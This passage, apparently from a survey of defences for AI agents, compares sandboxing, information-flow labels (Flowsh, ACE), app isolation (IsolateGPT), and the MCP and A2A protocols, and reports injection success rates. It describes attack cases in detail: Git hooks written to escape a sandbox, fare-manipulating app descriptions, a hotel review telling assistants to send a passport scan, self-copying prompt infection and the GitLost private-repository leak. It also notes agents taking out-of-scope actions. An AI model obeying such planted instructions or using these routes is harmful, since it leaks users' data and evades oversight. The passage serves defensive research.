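Jacob and colleagues put the boundary between reading the bug report and editing the code, and their bug-fixing agent lost most of its usefulness as a result. GitHub lets one agent do both and puts the boundary between the edited copy and the repository. The patch that crosses this boundary can hold about 8.4 million bits, compared with about 40 for the file and line numbers in Jacob and colleagues' experiment.

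GitHub can tolerate such a large message because ordinary code receives it. The program that applies a patch only adds and removes lines, whatever the text in the patch says. The parts of the request that select an operation are much closer to typed messages, since the maintainer has declared which operations exist and how often the agent may use each one.

A language model reads the patch in the detection job. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the detector. But the detector has no write permission, so at worst it passes a harmful patch on to the write job's other checks and the human reviewer.

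The trusted computing base is still large. It includes the virtual machine, the compiler, the firewall, the gateway, the credential proxy and the write job. The proxy keeps the agent from reading the key to the language model, but GitHub warns that other code in the agent's container may still be able to use the model through the proxy. GitHub describes the filter in step 3 as acting on the agent's tool calls. The activation job prepares the text of the triggering issue separately, and it is unclear whether the filter covers that text too.

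These protections also depend on the settings. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover jobs a maintainer adds or write permissions a maintainer grants directly. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* also lists an experimental option to merge pull requests automatically once they meet set conditions, which could bypass human review. GitHub's *Example* of an automated maintenance assistant lets the agent read strangers' issues, on the grounds that the system will reject any action the maintainer did not declare. That argument does not address harmful content in a declared action, such as a comment.

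Rashidi found that every enforcement system in the survey assumes an honest policy author and none handles mistakes in the policy. Such mistakes are common in similar tools. AI-powered GitHub Actions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run in thousands of public workflows, and Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports widespread misconfigurations, including in some very popular projects. Wiz sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such problems.

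### Files that run later

The protected files include package lists, GitHub workflow settings, scripts that Git runs automatically, and most hidden folders at the top of a repository. They also include README.md and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, because coding agents often load these into their context. A program or model outside the agent's container will later act on the contents of each of these files.

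A file that an agent writes is therefore also a message to any program that later reads it. Suppose an agent on a developer's computer works in a sandbox that lets it write only in the project folder. An injected instruction makes it write a Git hook, a script that Git runs at set points, such as before each commit. The sandbox allows this because the hook is in the project folder. When the developer next commits, Git runs the script outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions. Git is the confused deputy here because it uses the developer's authority to run a script that came from an attacker. An editor's task file or a terminal's startup file can be used in the same way. In July 2026, security researchers reported weaknesses of this kind in coding agents' sandboxes.

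The project folder is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. The designer cannot close it, because the developer wants the files, and cannot reduce it to typed values, because programs are free text. Blocking writes to hooks and startup files removes the cases where a tool runs a file automatically, but it does nothing about ordinary source code and tests, which the developer will eventually run.

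One answer is to run the project's code only inside the sandbox, so that the message never reaches a more privileged reader. This works for tests but not for software that has to be released. Another answer is to record where a file's contents came from, so that later steps can treat the file as possibly unsafe.

### Flowsh, a shell that tracks labels

Most sandboxes keep no such record. In October, GitHub (2026) released local sandboxes for its coding assistant Copilot, which restrict files, network addresses and credentials according to rules that the developer or employer sets. A command that downloads a web page is usually harmless, but it leaks data if the address contains something from a private file. A fixed rule has to either allow the site in both cases or block it in both.

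Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, which uses a language model to propose ways around such lists and then tries them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 lists that its developers collected from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The text of a command is a poor guide to what it will do, as the ping attack on Claude Code showed.

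In *FLOWSH*, published in November, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) extended the labels of FIDES to the command line. Four of them had also worked on FIDES. FIDES can check an email before sending it because the email tool's effects are known. FLOWSH instead runs each command in a sandbox, tracks what the command reads, and applies the policy to the command's effects.

A monitor in the core of the operating system records every file that the command opens, and a proxy records every network address it contacts. If F is the set of files and E the set of addresses, the label of command c is

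L(c) = L(context) ⊔ L(arguments) ⊔ L(every file in F) ⊔ L(every address in E)

As in FIDES, the result is only as trusted as its least trusted input, and only people who may read every input may read it. The term for arguments applies when the agent passes data to the command in variables. Flowsh puts the label L(c) on the command's output and on every file the command creates. If the command changes an existing file, Flowsh joins L(c) with the file's old label.

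Flowsh keeps these labels in extended attributes, small records that the file system stores with a file. The labels stay with the file after it is renamed and after the agent's session ends, so a command that reads the file next week inherits today's restrictions. Programs in the sandbox cannot change the labels. If the monitor misses an access, Flowsh assumes the command may have read anything and gives it the most restrictive label.

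The policy that Kim and colleagues tested treats files and network requests differently:

- Files: a trusted command may write anywhere. An untrusted command may write only in the project folder and the temporary folder, and even there it may not change protected files such as Git hooks. Flowsh holds all changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then checks them. If any change breaks the policy, the user approves or rejects all of them together, since half a set of changes could leave the project broken.
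- Network requests: Flowsh must check these before they leave, because it cannot take them back. A request may go out if the command is trusted or if the destination is allowed to read the data. Otherwise the proxy blocks it, and the agent can ask the user for permission to try again.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to compare a private project with related work on the web. One paper, a PDF, contains an instruction to install and run a package called acme-compare. Reading the PDF makes the agent's context untrusted. If the agent has not yet read anything private, it may still download the package, but the installation writes files outside the project folder, so Flowsh holds them back and asks the user to approve them. If the user approves and the package then opens the private design document, the command becomes both untrusted and private, so Flowsh would block it from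 sending the document to the attacker's server.

Flowsh's network policy, like the email policy in the FIDES tests, makes an exception for trusted decisions, so a command that has read nothing but trusted files may send private data anywhere. This leaves the data unprotected when the model itself makes a mistake. Developers can switch off the exception, but they will then get more requests for approval.

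### What Flowsh stopped, and what it cost

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 of their own tasks, which mixed office work with coding, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They ran every task three times. They also built 19 attacks, 11 of which tried to write a file that would run later. They assumed the attacker fully controlled the model's output once the model had read the planted text, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists injection.

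They ran each defence once with a perfect approver, who rejected every call that the attack had influenced and allowed all others, and once without an approver. The table shows attack success for the runs without an approver, and the figures in parentheses are approval requests per completed task.

| Defence | Own tasks, with approver | Terminal-Bench, with approver | Own tasks, no approver | Terminal-Bench, no approver | Attack success |
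|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% (6.7) | 77.5% (9.7) | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Sandbox modeled on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% (5.7) | 64.4% (10.0) | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% (0) | 1.9% (0) | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Labels without monitoring of commands | 60.8% (1.8) | 67.8% (9.4) | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% (1.2) | 67.8% (0.4) | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

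The strict sandbox blocked every attack, but it also blocked all file writes, so it was nearly useless for coding. In the sandbox modeled on Claude Code, one attack wrote an editor task file in all three runs, even though the sandbox's blocklist includes a file with that name.

The reduction in approval requests is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the two looser sandboxes request approval before every shell command, while real products let many commands run without asking. They did this because a sandbox cannot guarantee that any given command is safe. The timing of the requests is stronger evidence. In 39 of the 45 attack runs with an approver, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the user would not already have clicked through harmless requests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge not testing whether the information Flowsh provides helps people decide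 correctly.

Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. It did worst on tasks that combined untrusted and private data, completing 6 of 27 runs. A coding agent that reads a stranger's bug report in a company's private repository handles both kinds of data, so it would often need a human approver.

Each shell call in Flowsh took 0.41 to 0.98 seconds, compared with less than 0.08 in the sandbox that allows everything. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Flowsh also stops every process when a command ends, which caused 21 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. The same behavior would be a nuisance in web development, where programmers usually keep a local server running while they edit a site.

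The labels are also coarse. Flowsh gives everything from one network address the same label, so a project's official code on GitHub gets the same label as a stranger's. The developer's other tools don't use the labels. An editor outside the sandbox will open an untrusted file without checking its attributes, and Git does not store extended attributes, so a file loses its label when it is committed. After that, security depends largely on whoever reviews the change.

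### What a reviewer can catch

Review is the main reason to think coding is easier to secure than email or shopping. Review works well for small changes. A maintainer who expects a five-line correction to a leap-year rule will probably notice a sixth line that contacts an unknown server.

GitHub's default limits allow far more than that. At 40 characters a line, a patch of 1,024 KB holds about 26,000 lines, which nobody will read closely. The paid testers in Anthropic's approval study mostly accepted a plainly dangerous command, and a planted flaw in a long patch is much harder to see. Code review is more deliberate than answering a prompt, so the study does not show how often reviewers would miss such a flaw, but it gives little reason for confidence. Agents also take harmless but out-of-scope actions, at rates of up to 17.1% in a measurement Rashidi cites. A reviewer who is used to unrelated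 edits will be less surprised by a malicious one.

Automatic detection may not catch what tired reviewers miss. In RedCode, a benchmark that Rashidi describes, agents refused risky operations on the computer more readily than code with subtle flaws. GitHub's detector may also be worse at catching subtle flaws, and large patches can make it time out, though no changes go through when that happens. Smaller patches are a better remedy for reviewer fatigue. A post by GitHub describes a workflow called jsweep that cleans up code in small draft pull requests, each limited in scope and labeled by type of change.

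Review cannot stop a leak, because the leak happens while the agent is working, before the reviewer sees the patch. GitHub keeps passwords out of the agent's container, but the agent still needs to read code, which may be private. In July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed an attack it named GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider could extract data from private repositories by posting one crafted issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured and reports that it read a private repository and published the contents.

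The script that blanks out secrets would not have helped, because it searches for the exact values of known passwords and keys, not for private code. A rule based on labels could have stopped the leak, because the label on the private data would have limited who could read it. GitHub had said in March that it would add controls based on whether data was public or private. Until a workflow has such controls, it is safest to give an agent that reads public issues no access to private repositories.

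Deployment keys need more care because some tools create credential files while a job runs. Wiz found a way to steal such files that works partly because models do not recognize them as sensitive. A maintainer can avoid the problem by deploying the site in a separate job that runs only after the merge and contains no agent.

Proposed code can also do harm before anyone reviews it, because a CI system has to run the code to test a pull request. A prompt-injected agent could put an attack in an ordinary test file, which GitHub does not protect by default. If the CI job has access to a password, the test can send it to an attacker before anyone has read the patch. By default, GitHub does not start CI on pull requests from its own agents, so a maintainer can read the code first. The maintainer then has to review it without test results, and setting CI to start automatically removes this protection.

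Many web projects have another route of this kind, a hosting service that builds and publishes a preview of each proposed change. GitHub's setting may not control that service. The preview build should have no access to live data or to the keys for the real site.

Builds can also pass files to one another without review. To save time, many jobs keep a cache of downloaded packages and partly built files, and GitHub's agent job restores a cache at the start and saves one at the end. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that malicious content in a shared cache can reach released software or expose production secrets. It recommends turning off all caching in jobs that publish a release. If a release job reads from a cache that the agent could write to, the release can include unreviewed content even if a reviewer approved every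 line of the patch.

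## Third-party apps and agents with different owners

An assistant that compares taxi fares and attaches files to emails usually relies on apps from several companies. Each app supplies a plain-language description and functions the assistant can call. If the apps' descriptions and results share one context, a dishonest app can affect the others. The attacker may be the developer of a compartment or a stranger whose text ends up inside one.

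Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built an assistant of this kind, VanillaGPT, in *IsolateGPT* and gave it two ride apps. One app, Quick Ride, included an instruction to add $10 to every fare from its competitor, Metro Hail, and the model followed it. Data also leaked without an attack. When a user who had told a medical app about recent heart surgery later booked a flight, VanillaGPT passed the medical details to the travel app because that app's description contained a vague request for personal information.

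### A hub and one compartment per app

IsolateGPT gives each app a compartment called a spoke, with its own process, memory and copy of the language model. A central hub receives the user's requests, and spokes can communicate with one another only through the hub. In the hub and in every spoke, ordinary code called the operator handles all messages, so an injected instruction cannot change where they go. The operating system limits what each process can do, and each app may contact only its own internet domain.

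Suppose a user asks the assistant to email John Doe the file annual_report.pdf from a cloud drive. The request goes through these steps:

1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps. It chooses the email app to do the task and the cloud drive app to help.
2. The hub shows the user any stored data that the email app needs, such as John's address. If the user agrees to share it, the hub starts the email spoke and passes on the data and the request.
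3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. It can see which functions IsolateGPT supports but not which apps the user has installed. Its operator asks the hub for the file function. The hub compares this with its own plan and asks the user for permission, adding a warning if the plan did not include the function.
4. The hub returns the required formats for the request and the response, with a temporary identifier for the cloud drive spoke. The email app does not learn the drive app's name.
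5. The email spoke sends a request for the file in that format. The user approves it, the hub relays it, and the drive spoke's operator checks the format before the drive spoke's model reads it.
6. The drive spoke sends back the file. The user approves this too, and the email spoke's operator checks the format.
7. The email app asks to send the message. The user has to approve every irreversible action, even after permanently allowing the two apps to work together.

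One attachment can therefore take five approvals. Users can reduce this number by granting most permissions for a session or permanently. Wu and colleagues also suggest letting spokes check simple types, such as dates, integers and web addresses, without asking the user. This is reasonable for dates and integers with a sensible range, but a correctly formatted web address can carry stolen data, as the image address did in the attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

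The hub's warning depends on which apps try to communicate, not on what they send. Suppose a malicious email makes the email spoke request a salary file instead of the annual report. A file request from the email app to the drive was expected, so the hub would give no warning. The user would have to notice the wrong file name in step 5.

### Attacks and overhead

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks, mostly from an existing benchmark called InjecAgent, with both systems using OpenAI's GPT-4. In IsolateGPT, an attack could reach another app or the hub's data only if the user gave permission, so the researchers counted how often the system asked for it. Averaged over each group of attacks, their figures come to:

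| Goal of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Led to a permission request in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another app do something harmful | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal data from another app | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data stored by the system | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

Every one of these permission requests included a warning. No attack would succeed if users always refused, and up to 7.6% would if they always agreed. In Anthropic's experiment, most paid testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that the real success rate would be well above zero, although IsolateGPT's explicit warnings might lower it. The perfect warning rate is probably also due in part to the benchmark. Its attacks tend to call apps unrelated to the user's task, which makes them easier to spot than the salary file case would be.

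Isolation did not make the assistant less accurate. On tasks in which several apps had to work together, both systems gave the right final answer 95% of the time. Isolation did make the assistant slower, by less than 30% for about three-quarters of the 103 test queries. That figure understates the slowdown when apps are used, because 42 of the queries used none. With one app, the average time rose from 32 to 39 seconds. When apps had to work together, it nearly doubled, from 25 to 49 seconds, mainly because each spoke does its own planning. The researchers' program approved all permission requests automatically, so these times exclude the time a user would spend reading and clicking. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

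### Three attacks on IsolateGPT

A year later, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, demonstrated three attacks on IsolateGPT, using the same ride apps:

- Planner manipulation: Quick Ride's description told the hub's planner to leave Metro Hail out of any fare comparison. The planner obeyed, and the user saw only Quick Ride's fare.
- Execution manager hijack: Quick Ride returned an instruction to report an inflated fare for Metro Hail. Its spoke repeated the instruction word for word, and the model that put the answers together followed it.
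- Execution flow disruption: one app returned a claim that all fare apps were compromised and used for illegal activities. IsolateGPT stopped before running the other app and told the user there had been a technical problem.

The first attack breaks Wu and colleagues' explicit assumption that someone has checked the app descriptions. That assumption fits poorly with another they made, that attackers could trick users into installing apps from outside the official store, where nobody may have checked anything.

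The other two attacks are more damaging because they pass through a channel that IsolateGPT was meant to control. Li and colleagues describe this part of the system as a second language model in the hub, the execution manager, which reads each app's output and chooses the next app. Wu and colleagues instead describe an empty spoke, which has a model but no app and combines the results of independent apps. In both accounts, one model reads text from both ride apps together. Separate processes kept Quick Ride's code away from Metro Hail, but the assistant still had to compare the two fares, and Quick Ride's fare arrived as free text.

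### Planning without knowing the apps

Li and colleagues' own system, ACE, takes its name from the three stages in which it handles a request: abstract, concrete and execute.

In the first stage, a language model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL, which also plans in advance, shows its planner the tool descriptions, but ACE's planner does not know which apps are installed. It invents abstract apps, each with a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. For a request to summarize a document, the plan might be:

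```
def main():
    doc: str = DocumentLoader(filename="report.txt")
    res: str = TextSummarizer(text=doc)
    display(res)
```

In the second stage, ACE chooses an installed app for each abstract one. It first narrows the candidates by comparing descriptions numerically. A second model then judges each pair of abstract and installed apps separately, so it isn't given Quick Ride's description when it judges Metro Hail. An app can still exaggerate its own abilities to get chosen, but it can't get a competitor removed.

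If several combinations of apps would work, ACE prefers one over another only if the privileges it needs are a strict subset of the other's. For example, ACE prefers a plan that needs network and file access to one that also needs system control. If one plan needs only the network and the other needs only files, ACE chooses at random.

Ordinary code then checks the flow of data through the whole plan. Each app f has a clearance, L(f), such as "personal" or "financial". It may receive inputs x₁ to xₙ only if

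L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ) → L(f)

ACE gives the app's output the label L(f), because the app may have used anything it was cleared to see. It would therefore reject a plan that loads bank details, labeled financial, and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. A loop may leak data only on a later pass. In one example, each pass sends the variable a over the network and then loads bank details into a, so the first pass sends an empty string and the second sends the bank details. ACE catches this by checking the loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing.

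The check relies on the user to label each request and every source of information, and ACE cannot detect leaks of data the user labeled wrongly. Labeling all of an app's output with its full clearance also makes the rules stricter than necessary. For example, if an app is cleared for medical and financial data, even the time of day it returns would carry both labels.

In the third stage, each app runs in its own container with the privileges it needs. The plan runs in another container, which cannot access files or call an app directly. A trusted program, the orchestrator, carries every message between the containers and checks the message's type. It can also stop an app that runs too long.

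ACE's planning models never read what an app returns. If Quick Ride's function must return a decimal, the plan can compare that decimal with Metro Hail's fare. An instruction in English returned in its place would fail the type check. If the function returns a string, the instruction passes the check, but the plan only stores or displays it. Quick Ride can still return a false fare. An app that contains a language model could also follow instructions in text from another app, though this could not change the plan.

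Li and colleagues tested ACE on all 1,054 InjecAgent cases, and it never ran an attacker's app. It also stopped three attacks the researchers designed themselves. The InjecAgent result follows almost directly from the design, because the plan fixes which apps will run before the malicious output arrives. The result is good evidence that the program follows the design, but false data did not count as a failure in the test.

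ACE completed 75.2% of the users' requests with its best pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for the matching. In 17.9% of cases it failed to match the right app. The other failures came later, for instance because the arguments did not fit. With GPT-4o for both steps, it completed only 47.2%. Li and colleagues did not report how an unprotected assistant did on the same requests, so it is unclear how much the design lowers the completion rate. ACE also handles only one request at a time and, like CaMeL, cannot add unforeseen steps.

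### What the open protocols settle

A single developer controls the hub in IsolateGPT, and the same is true of the orchestrator in ACE. When an assistant deals with another company's server or agent, no single party controls both ends, so the two sides have to agree on a protocol.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. In an MCP connection, the client is the part of the assistant that makes requests, and the server offers the tools. A separate authorization server can ask the user for consent and issue an access token, which the client presents with each request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, the authorization server establishes who the caller is and what access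 they were granted. The MCP server then checks the token and applies its own rules.

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires clients to name the server they want a token for and servers to reject tokens issued for other servers. Without this rule, a dishonest calendar company could take the token a user gave its server and present it to the user's file store, which might accept it. The rule prevents one form of the confused deputy problem.

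The same revision removed sessions from the Model Context Protocol. According to the revision's list of changes, each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. An agent's model may therefore see these handles and could leak them. A server should treat a handle only as a reference and still check that the token's owner may use it.

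WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, noted in September that authorization remains optional. An earlier Model Context Protocol text instructs servers that run on the user's own computer to take credentials from their environment instead. This is convenient, but any such server can use whatever credentials it finds there.

MCP also lets servers describe their tools' behavior with four hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog says clients must not trust these hints unless they trust the server, since a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. It adds that risk depends on which tools are combined. Researchers have shown an attack that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a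 tool for running code, which provided the way out. At the time of the post, GitHub and OpenAI were drafting a proposal for hints about trust and sensitivity, which could help a client notice such combinations.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for delegating work to another agent. The Agentic AI Foundation took it over in August 2026, five months after version 1.0 was finalized. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a message to start a task, which produces results called artifacts. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* deliberately lets agents hide their plans and tools from one another. This protects business secrets, but the receiver of a result can't see what the other agent read to produce it.

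| | MCP (July 2026 revision) | A2A (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | An access token, if the server uses authorization | Credentials sent with each web request, which the server must check |
| What the caller may do | The server enforces the limits set in the token and its own rules | The server enforces access rules for each skill on its card |
| What crosses | Calls to named tools, and their results | Text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data |
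| Whether the content is safe to act on | The client has to decide | The receiving agent has to decide |

A2A agents can sign their cards. As the Agentic AI Foundation describes, before signing, the signer puts the card into a standard form, with fixed spacing and a fixed order of entries, so that identical cards produce identical data. The receiver fetches the signer's public key and checks the signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that a valid signature proves who signed the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent is safe. The signature also doesn't cover the messages that the agent sends later.

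Suppose a user's assistant asks a hotel chain's agent for a room. The hotel's agent has a signed card, the connection is encrypted and both sides have logged in correctly. The hotel's agent reads guest reviews to answer a question about noise, and one review tells AI assistants to send a scan of the guest's passport to an outside address. The agent copies this line into its reply, and the attacker's instruction reaches the user's assistant. The reply passes every check in the protocol because it comes from the right sender, nobody has changed it on the way and text is a permitted format.

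### When a summary becomes more trusted than its source

The same thing can happen inside one company's system, where the receiver has even less reason to be suspicious. A main agent often sends a sub-agent to read web pages and report back. Sub-agent trust escalation occurs when the main agent would ignore an instruction on a web page but follows the same instruction in the sub-agent's report, trusting it more only because the sub-agent rewrote it.

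With ω for how far the system trusts a text or an agent, the right label for a summary is

ω(summary) = ω(source) ⊓ ω(sub-agent)

The summary is then no more trustworthy than the less trusted of the two. A system that treats every internal message as its own work makes the mistake of using ω(sub-agent) alone. The execution manager hijack on IsolateGPT worked because the model that compared the fares received Quick Ride's instruction as an answer from one of the system's own spokes. The notification agent tested by Peters-Gill et al. made the same mistake when it treated a colleague's plain-text request as coming from its user.

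An attack can spread through many agents. In *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), one of the experiments Jing and colleagues cite, a malicious prompt contained an instruction to copy the whole prompt into the agent's output. The next agent to read that output received the same instruction, so the attacker needed to reach only the first agent.

Having more agents check the work may therefore not help if they all read the same text. Jing and colleagues also cite attacks that spread harmful content through debate between agents, where it can become the group's consensus. Shared memory makes recovery harder because a poisoned entry can affect later tasks even after someone has removed the first compromised agent. To clean up, the operator has to find which message started the problem and which agents used it.

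Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, warn that a malicious page can affect agents that never visit it, through summaries, extracted data and delegated subtasks. They recommend that every message mark which parts are instructions and which are content, and that the protocol enforce the distinction, because one agent that mixes them can reintroduce the injection. Marking alone is weak protection because a language model may still obey instructions in the content. Marks help much more if ordinary code acts on them, as FIDES does with its labels.

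### Firewalls between agents

Some tasks require an assistant to talk with an agent that has different interests. For example, an assistant planning a trip has to negotiate with hotels and airlines, which want to learn about the customer and sell more. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, proposes two filters around the user's assistant for such tasks.

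The first filter works on the user's data before the assistant receives it. In the paper's example, it changes the user's home address just enough to remove identifying details while keeping it useful for the task. An assistant looking for flights, for instance, might need the city but not the street. The second filter translates free-text messages from other agents into a closed language, a fixed set of expressions that the developer controls. The system derives the rules for both filters from earlier conversations about the same kind of task.

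Filtering the data before the assistant sees it is safer than checking what the assistant sends, because an assistant that has only the city cannot reveal the street address. A filter on outgoing messages would have to recognize the address even if an injected instruction had made the assistant encode it or spread it over several replies. However, one filtering rule rarely suits a whole task. Booking an airport taxi requires the street address, so the filter has to release it at that step, and only to the taxi company. Details that are harmless separately, such as a district, a travel date and the ages of three children, can also identify someone when combined.

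The closed language protects the assistant the same way as the typed messages Jacob and colleagues tested. A hotel agent's long sales pitch might become a room type, a price and a cancellation date, with no way to include an instruction about passports. The translator has to read the hostile text, which could manipulate it, so ordinary code should reject any output outside the closed language. The hotel can still use the language to lie, for example by claiming that only one room is left.

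Rules learned from earlier conversations also reflect how assistants behaved in them. If those assistants gave hotels a date of birth that the hotels did not need, the filter may learn to allow it. A developer should review the rules before using them, and someone has to extend them when a hotel asks a new, legitimate question.

### What the receiver should check

A receiver can do more if the message arrives with a record that ordinary code can read. The hotel's reply might look like this:

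```
sender:   booking agent of the hotel chain
sources:  room database, guest reviews
content:  room = double, price = 140, quiet = yes
purpose:  choose a hotel for trip 4471
expires:  18:00 today
```

The receiving program, not its language model, should check each line before the model sees the content:

- Sender: the program checks the credentials and confirms that they were issued for this connection. It then looks up what this sender may do. A hotel may offer a room but may not ask for files.
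- Source of the content: the program gives the content the label of its least trusted source. Within one system, the code that runs the agents should write this line, because a hijacked model could leave the reviews out. When the message comes from another company, the receiver can't verify the line at all and should treat the whole content as untrusted, whatever sources it lists.
- Permitted form: the program applies the rules for typed messages, so the price must fall within a sensible range and the room type must come from a list that the receiver wrote. Any free text goes to the user or to a model without tools.
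- Purpose: the message must answer a question that the receiver asked as part of a current task, and the receiver may use the answer only for that task. The same check on requests would catch the salary file in the IsolateGPT example, if the hub compared the requested file name with the one the user gave.
- Expiry: the program rejects the message after its deadline, and any permission that came with it ends when the task does. Otherwise an attacker could resend an old approval, or an app that the user trusted last year could use a permanent permission after a new owner buys it.

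The existing protocols help most with the first of these checks. A developer can use the identifiers on A2A tasks to check the purpose. Tokens can expire after a short time, but this limits only the sender's access and does not show whether the price in the message is still valid. The source of the content is the hardest to establish between companies, because A2A lets the other agent keep its work hidden. The receiver should therefore look up the room and its price in the hotel's own booking system before paying.

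## What differs between domains and what they share

A hotel review, a bug report and a stranger's email can all carry a prompt injection. What the attacker gains and where best to stop the attack both depend on what the agent can access and do.

| | Office assistant | Coding agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the input | Anyone who can send an email or an invitation, or edit a shared file | Anyone who can report a bug in a public project, and the authors of every package it uses | The owner of any site the agent visits, its advertisers, and other people who post there |
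| What is secret | Mail, calendars and files, each with its own permitted readers | Passwords and keys, private code, customer data in logs | Everything in the accounts where the user is logged in |
| Which actions nobody can undo | Sending a message or a payment | Leaking a key, publishing a release, deleting live data | Sending a message, submitting a form, making some purchases |
| Whether actions have a fixed meaning | Mostly, since an email tool always sends email | File edits do, shell commands do not | No, since the effect of a click depends on the page |
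| Who can judge an approval | The user, who knows who should get a message but often can't read a shell command | A developer, who can read a short patch but tires of frequent prompts | The user, if the request shows the exact item, text or recipient |
| Where a program can enforce a rule | At the tool call, using labels on the data | At the edge of the sandbox, on files, network traffic and the finished patch | In the browser, on origins, page elements or requests to the site |

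The rows on meaning and enforcement are connected, because a program can apply a rule only where it can determine what an action will do. It can determine this for an office assistant's tool calls and a coding agent's finished patch, but not for a browser agent's clicks.

Browser agents can open URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Anthropic notes that an attacker who gains influence over the agent can exploit all of these actions. A click can also take effect immediately, leaving no draft to review.

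The columns describe kinds of work, and one product may do all of them. Cowork, for example, handles files, runs code and operates a browser. Suppose an employer lets an assistant's email tool write only to colleagues. If the assistant can also open the user's webmail in a browser, it can still write to anybody from there. The employer has to enforce the same list of recipients in the browser or keep the assistant out of webmail.

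### Attack rates by type of product

Test results may be an unreliable guide to which domain needs the strongest isolation. Anthropic published a detailed breakdown in September 2026 in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, but it has released newer models since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 can be more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Fable 5.1 figures are one version behind.

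The coding and computer-use tests used probes as safeguards, which inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which adds the action classifier to the probes. "Computer use" means that the agent operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with at least one success, off / on |
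|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan ranks the domains differently from these figures, which make coding look by far the most dangerous. It tested Fable 5.1, without the probes, on 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the category closest to office work. In February, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In a desktop environment, however, 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts without safeguards, and 57.1% with them.

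One reason for the disagreement is that the tests used different attackers. Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios it later used for the test, but trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, the weaker attacker succeeded 2.68% of the time and the stronger one 90.93%, a far larger gap than any between domains in the table. The browser attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1.

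The coding figures also provide little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers whenever one of Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity misuse flags a request. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests with the earlier attacker and 2,826 with the stronger one, and none of those attacks succeeded. The fallback happens much less often in the browser test, although it still accounts for 21 of the 29 successful attacks there. Users get the same fallback, so the figures do describe the product, but they partly measure how often coding tasks trigger a filter.

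The number of attempts complicates the comparison further. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, an attacker with k attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

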